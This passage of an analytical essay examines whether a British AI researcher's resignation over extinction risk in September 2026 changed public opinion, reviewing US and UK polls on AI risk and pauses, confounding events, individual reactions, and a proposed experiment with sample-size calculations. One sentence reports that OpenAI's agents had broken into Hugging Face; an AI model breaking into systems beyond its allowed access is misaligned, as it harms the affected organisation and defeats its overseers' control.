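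The rise among liberals is large, but it built up over about three years, and the comparison can't show how much of it came after 8 September. The lack of any rise among conservatives is also hard to explain if costly acts were driving opinion, since Coxon gave up the same shares whoever was reading about him. Conservatives may have doubted his sincerity more, but politics is a simpler explanation, because President Trump opposed slowing AI down. A poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September found a similar divide. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

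The question about concern is also an imperfect measure of belief, because it mixes how likely people think extinction is with how much they mind. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible. After a month of alarming headlines, more people could say they are concerned even if nobody's estimate has changed.

Small changes in a survey question's wording can also affect the answers. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That figure can't fill the gap in the data before September, because the question didn't name AI and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

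### The Politico poll

The most widely reported poll after the resignation came from Public First, a London research company, which surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none.

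Politico added up the first three answers and reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, a figure quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But people who see a very small risk also think it could happen, so on a literal reading the total is 78%. Counting only "almost certainly" and "significant" gives 37%. None of these totals shows a change in opinion, because nobody had asked a similar sample the question in August.

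Public First also asked whether to pause the development of more advanced AI, and 48% of Americans said yes. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* had found 67% in favour. The table shows why the two figures can't be compared, so they aren't evidence that support collapsed just after the industry's most famous warning. It also includes a British poll that Opinium carried out in September for the radio station LBC.

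| Who answered | What they chose between | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,509 US adults, 30 July to 4 August 2025 (Verasight) | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| 2,064 US adults, 13 to 15 September 2026 (Public First) | A pause, because AI is already advanced enough, or further development for its benefits | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing, 22% unsure |
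| UK adults, September 2026 (Opinium) | Several options, including a pause on the most powerful systems until safeguards are stronger, and a complete stop | 37% for a pause, 18% for a stop |

Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and described it as temporary. Public First gave respondents a positive reason to continue developing AI, judging by the paraphrase in a Ukrainian report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Either difference could change the answers of many people who had never thought about the subject.

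In the Politico poll, 22% of all adults didn't know whether they wanted a pause, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of people on the left. People outside those two groups, many of whom probably didn't vote in 2024, must therefore have been much less sure. They may also have heard the least about Coxon.

Public First asked 12,407 people in six countries the same questions. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain. Britain's higher figure is weak evidence that Coxon, who is British, had more influence there, because Canada was less than a point behind and the margin of error for each country was 2.2 points.

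Later polls asked about less extreme dangers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reported a survey of 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They generally wanted development to slow down rather than stop. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by then, so people could worry about this without accepting the catastrophe claim. In early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

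### A crowded fortnight

Even perfect polls from 7 and 15 September couldn't have isolated the effect of the resignation, because so much else happened in between.

On Sunday 6 September, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep growing so quickly, and called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report, also notes that Coxon resigned on the day OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had worked on for almost a century. A reader impressed by the result might find superintelligence more plausible without knowing or caring what any researcher had given up.

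Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon within hours. Coxon posted his thread on the evening of 8 September, California time. The technology site The Next Web had published a report on both men by shortly after midnight, Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. So even some of the earliest readers learned of the resignation and Hubinger's warning from the same article.

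On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Public First began its survey the next day and finished on 15 September, when Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, were the main speakers at a meeting in Washington to demand a stronger response to AI. YouGov's introduction to *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a series of warnings that week, not to a single resignation.

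The resignation may have caused some of these events. Amodei might not have published his essay that week without Coxon, in which case Coxon deserves part of the credit for anyone the essay persuaded. But this influence would differ from the kind Henrich describes. A reader who trusts Amodei could come to fear AI because a chief executive said it was dangerous, without ever thinking about Coxon's sincerity.

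If a survey happened to be under way on 8 September, pollsters can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after it. This removes the effects of most events in other weeks, but not those of the Navier–Stokes announcement or Hubinger's warning. With 2,000 people in each group, a difference of up to about three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

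Testing the theory also requires separating the effect of Coxon's warning from the additional effect of what he gave up to make it. Hubinger is the closest comparison, since he gave a similar warning and kept his job. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* used Hubinger's warning as its example of one from an insider when it explained where British concern had come from. His estimate evidently attracted attention without a sacrifice, though it might have attracted much less if Coxon had not resigned first.

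### Admiring the man and rejecting the forecast

The polls don't show how people reasoned from the resignation to their views on AI. None of the poll questions quoted above was about whether AI researchers mean what they say. Individual reactions give a better idea of where the reasoning fails, although most did not come from outsiders.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage, according to Hindustan Times. But he questioned Coxon's claims about the future and condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Nvidia makes its money from the growth of AI, so Huang would have reason to dismiss the forecast whatever he thought of it. It would have suited him better to call the resignation a stunt, so his praise suggests he thought Coxon was sincere.

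Huang's position is consistent. Someone who thinks AI researchers are bad at predicting superintelligence can admire Coxon without changing their own estimate.

The AI enthusiasts who saw a coordinated plot didn't take the resignation at face value. They thought some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had promoted it for political ends. A larger sacrifice might not have changed their minds, because anyone who expects a movement to reward a resignation will discount the sacrifice.

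Both supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the label, saying he had disclosed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, is a more typical outsider. He told the Associated Press, in the story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. On the danger to humanity, he mentioned the film *The Terminator*. He didn't know where AI would end up, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview can't support a general conclusion, but he had evidently picked up the idea of a catastrophe from somewhere other than a resignation.

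### What people did

The strongest claim about action comes from Opinium's poll, in which almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Most of them had only cut down. About a third of adults aged 18 to 34 reported stopping or cutting down. Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the warnings were affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

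These answers are weak evidence of a change in behaviour. People are often wrong about how much they use something, and even more often about why. Mentioning the warnings in the question also encourages worried people to give them as the reason. A record of how often the same people used chatbots in August and October would be stronger evidence. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half of Britons still used AI every week, and that their concerns, especially about privacy and trust, did not appear to stop them. Both polls could be right, since someone who has cut down may still use a chatbot every week.

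Using a chatbot less is also an odd response to the catastrophe claim. Coxon had said that only political action would slow the companies down, and a household that cancels a subscription has almost no effect on whether anyone builds superintelligence. Cutting back is a poor display for persuading others too, because friends are unlikely to notice, and those who do may assume the reason is privacy or boredom.

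The most useful figures on political action predate the resignation. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

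By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a priority. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding in the published figures makes the 7% approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as an important issue.

An observer who applied Henrich's theory to the voters themselves might reasonably doubt that they hold the frightening belief they profess, because they don't act as if they do. Ticking "likely" in a survey requires no sacrifice, and some respondents may have meant only that they dislike AI or can imagine it going badly. Others may hold the belief but see no point in making it a political priority when neither party seems likely to help.

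Politico's figures have the same limitation, because supporting a pause in an online survey is much easier than calling a legislator or changing one's vote. If the resignation turned existing worry into political action, the 6% in Jain's poll is the figure that should have risen.

### An experiment

An experiment could isolate the effect of giving up money, which the polls can't do. All participants would read the same statement of the catastrophe claim, from an invented person who had recently left an AI company. A randomly chosen half would read that she left two months before shares worth $2 million were due to vest, and the other half that she left two months after. She resigns and speaks out in both versions, so only the money differs. This design avoids a problem with the climate studies, which compared advocates who followed their own advice with others who conspicuously ignored it.

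Her expertise would vary too. For half of each group, she would have trained the company's most advanced models, and for the other half, she would have managed its office leases. An office manager can show as much fear by giving up as many shares, but she has no special knowledge of whether that fear is justified.

Participants would first estimate, from 0 to 100%, the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity this century. A percentage is better here than a question about concern. It is also better than asking whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", as YouGov (2026) asked Britons on 10 September, because someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 9% could give the same answer both times.

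Participants would next receive a $5 bonus and decide how much of it to give to an organisation the speaker had recommended. The donation would then be connected to the speaker, which it was not in Niella and colleagues' hypocrisy study. At the end, participants would say whether they thought the speaker believed her own warning and what an unworried employee would have lost by leaving when she did. Asking about sincerity earlier would reveal the purpose of the experiment.

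If people reason as in the earlier worked example, the sacrifice should make both speakers seem more sincere but make only the researcher's warning more believable. If the office manager's sacrifice changes beliefs just as much, people are probably responding to admiration or drama rather than working out what an informed person thinks. If participants react as Huang did, they will find the speaker more sincere but won't change their beliefs. If they don't find her more sincere either, they may already have thought she was sincere, or may not have understood what she gave up.

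The experiment would need to be large to detect an effect the size of the one in the worked example, where the resignation raised the probability of the catastrophe claim by 3.3 percentage points. If participants' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the effect size is *d* = 3.3 ÷ 25 = 0.13. The solar researchers' last experiment, on four rarer practices, found a larger effect, *d* = 0.33.

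Researchers usually choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, at the conventional 5% significance level. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

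Testing whether the sacrifice matters more for an expert than for an office manager takes four times as many people as testing whether it matters for one of them. The researcher has to estimate the effect for each and subtract one from the other, which combines the errors in both estimates. Each group must therefore be twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two. The last column of the table assumes that the sacrifice has the stated effect for the expert and none for the office manager.

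| Effect of the sacrifice (*d*) | People per group, comparing two groups | Total for two groups | Total for four groups, to test whether expertise matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 144 | 288 | 1,150 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 784 | 3,140 |
| 0.13 | 900 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,500 |

An experiment with a sample size based on the solar result would therefore probably miss an effect as small as the one in the worked example. To detect *d* = 0.10 and test the role of expertise, researchers would need about as many people as Public First surveyed in all six countries combined.

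The simplest design would cost much less. A polling company that already surveys 2,000 Americans could show half of them the version that mentions the forfeited shares and the other half the version that doesn't. With about 1,000 people in each group, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations.

Donations are harder to study, because most people are likely to keep the money. If 10% of participants donated when the speaker kept her shares and 13% when she lost them, detecting the difference would take about 1,770 people in each group. Researchers could also count how many participants follow a link to write to their legislator. That is closer to what someone like Coxon wants outsiders to do, but even fewer participants would probably do it.

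Many participants in a study run after September 2026 would already have heard of Coxon, which could weaken the effect of reading about another sacrifice. Researchers could ask at the end of the study whether participants remember the case and compare those who do with those who don't, although the two groups will differ in other ways.

Researchers should also contact participants again a month later, since people who read about a real resignation may forget it in the weeks before an election or a vote in Congress. If they expect a third of participants not to reply, they will need to recruit one and a half times as many at the start.
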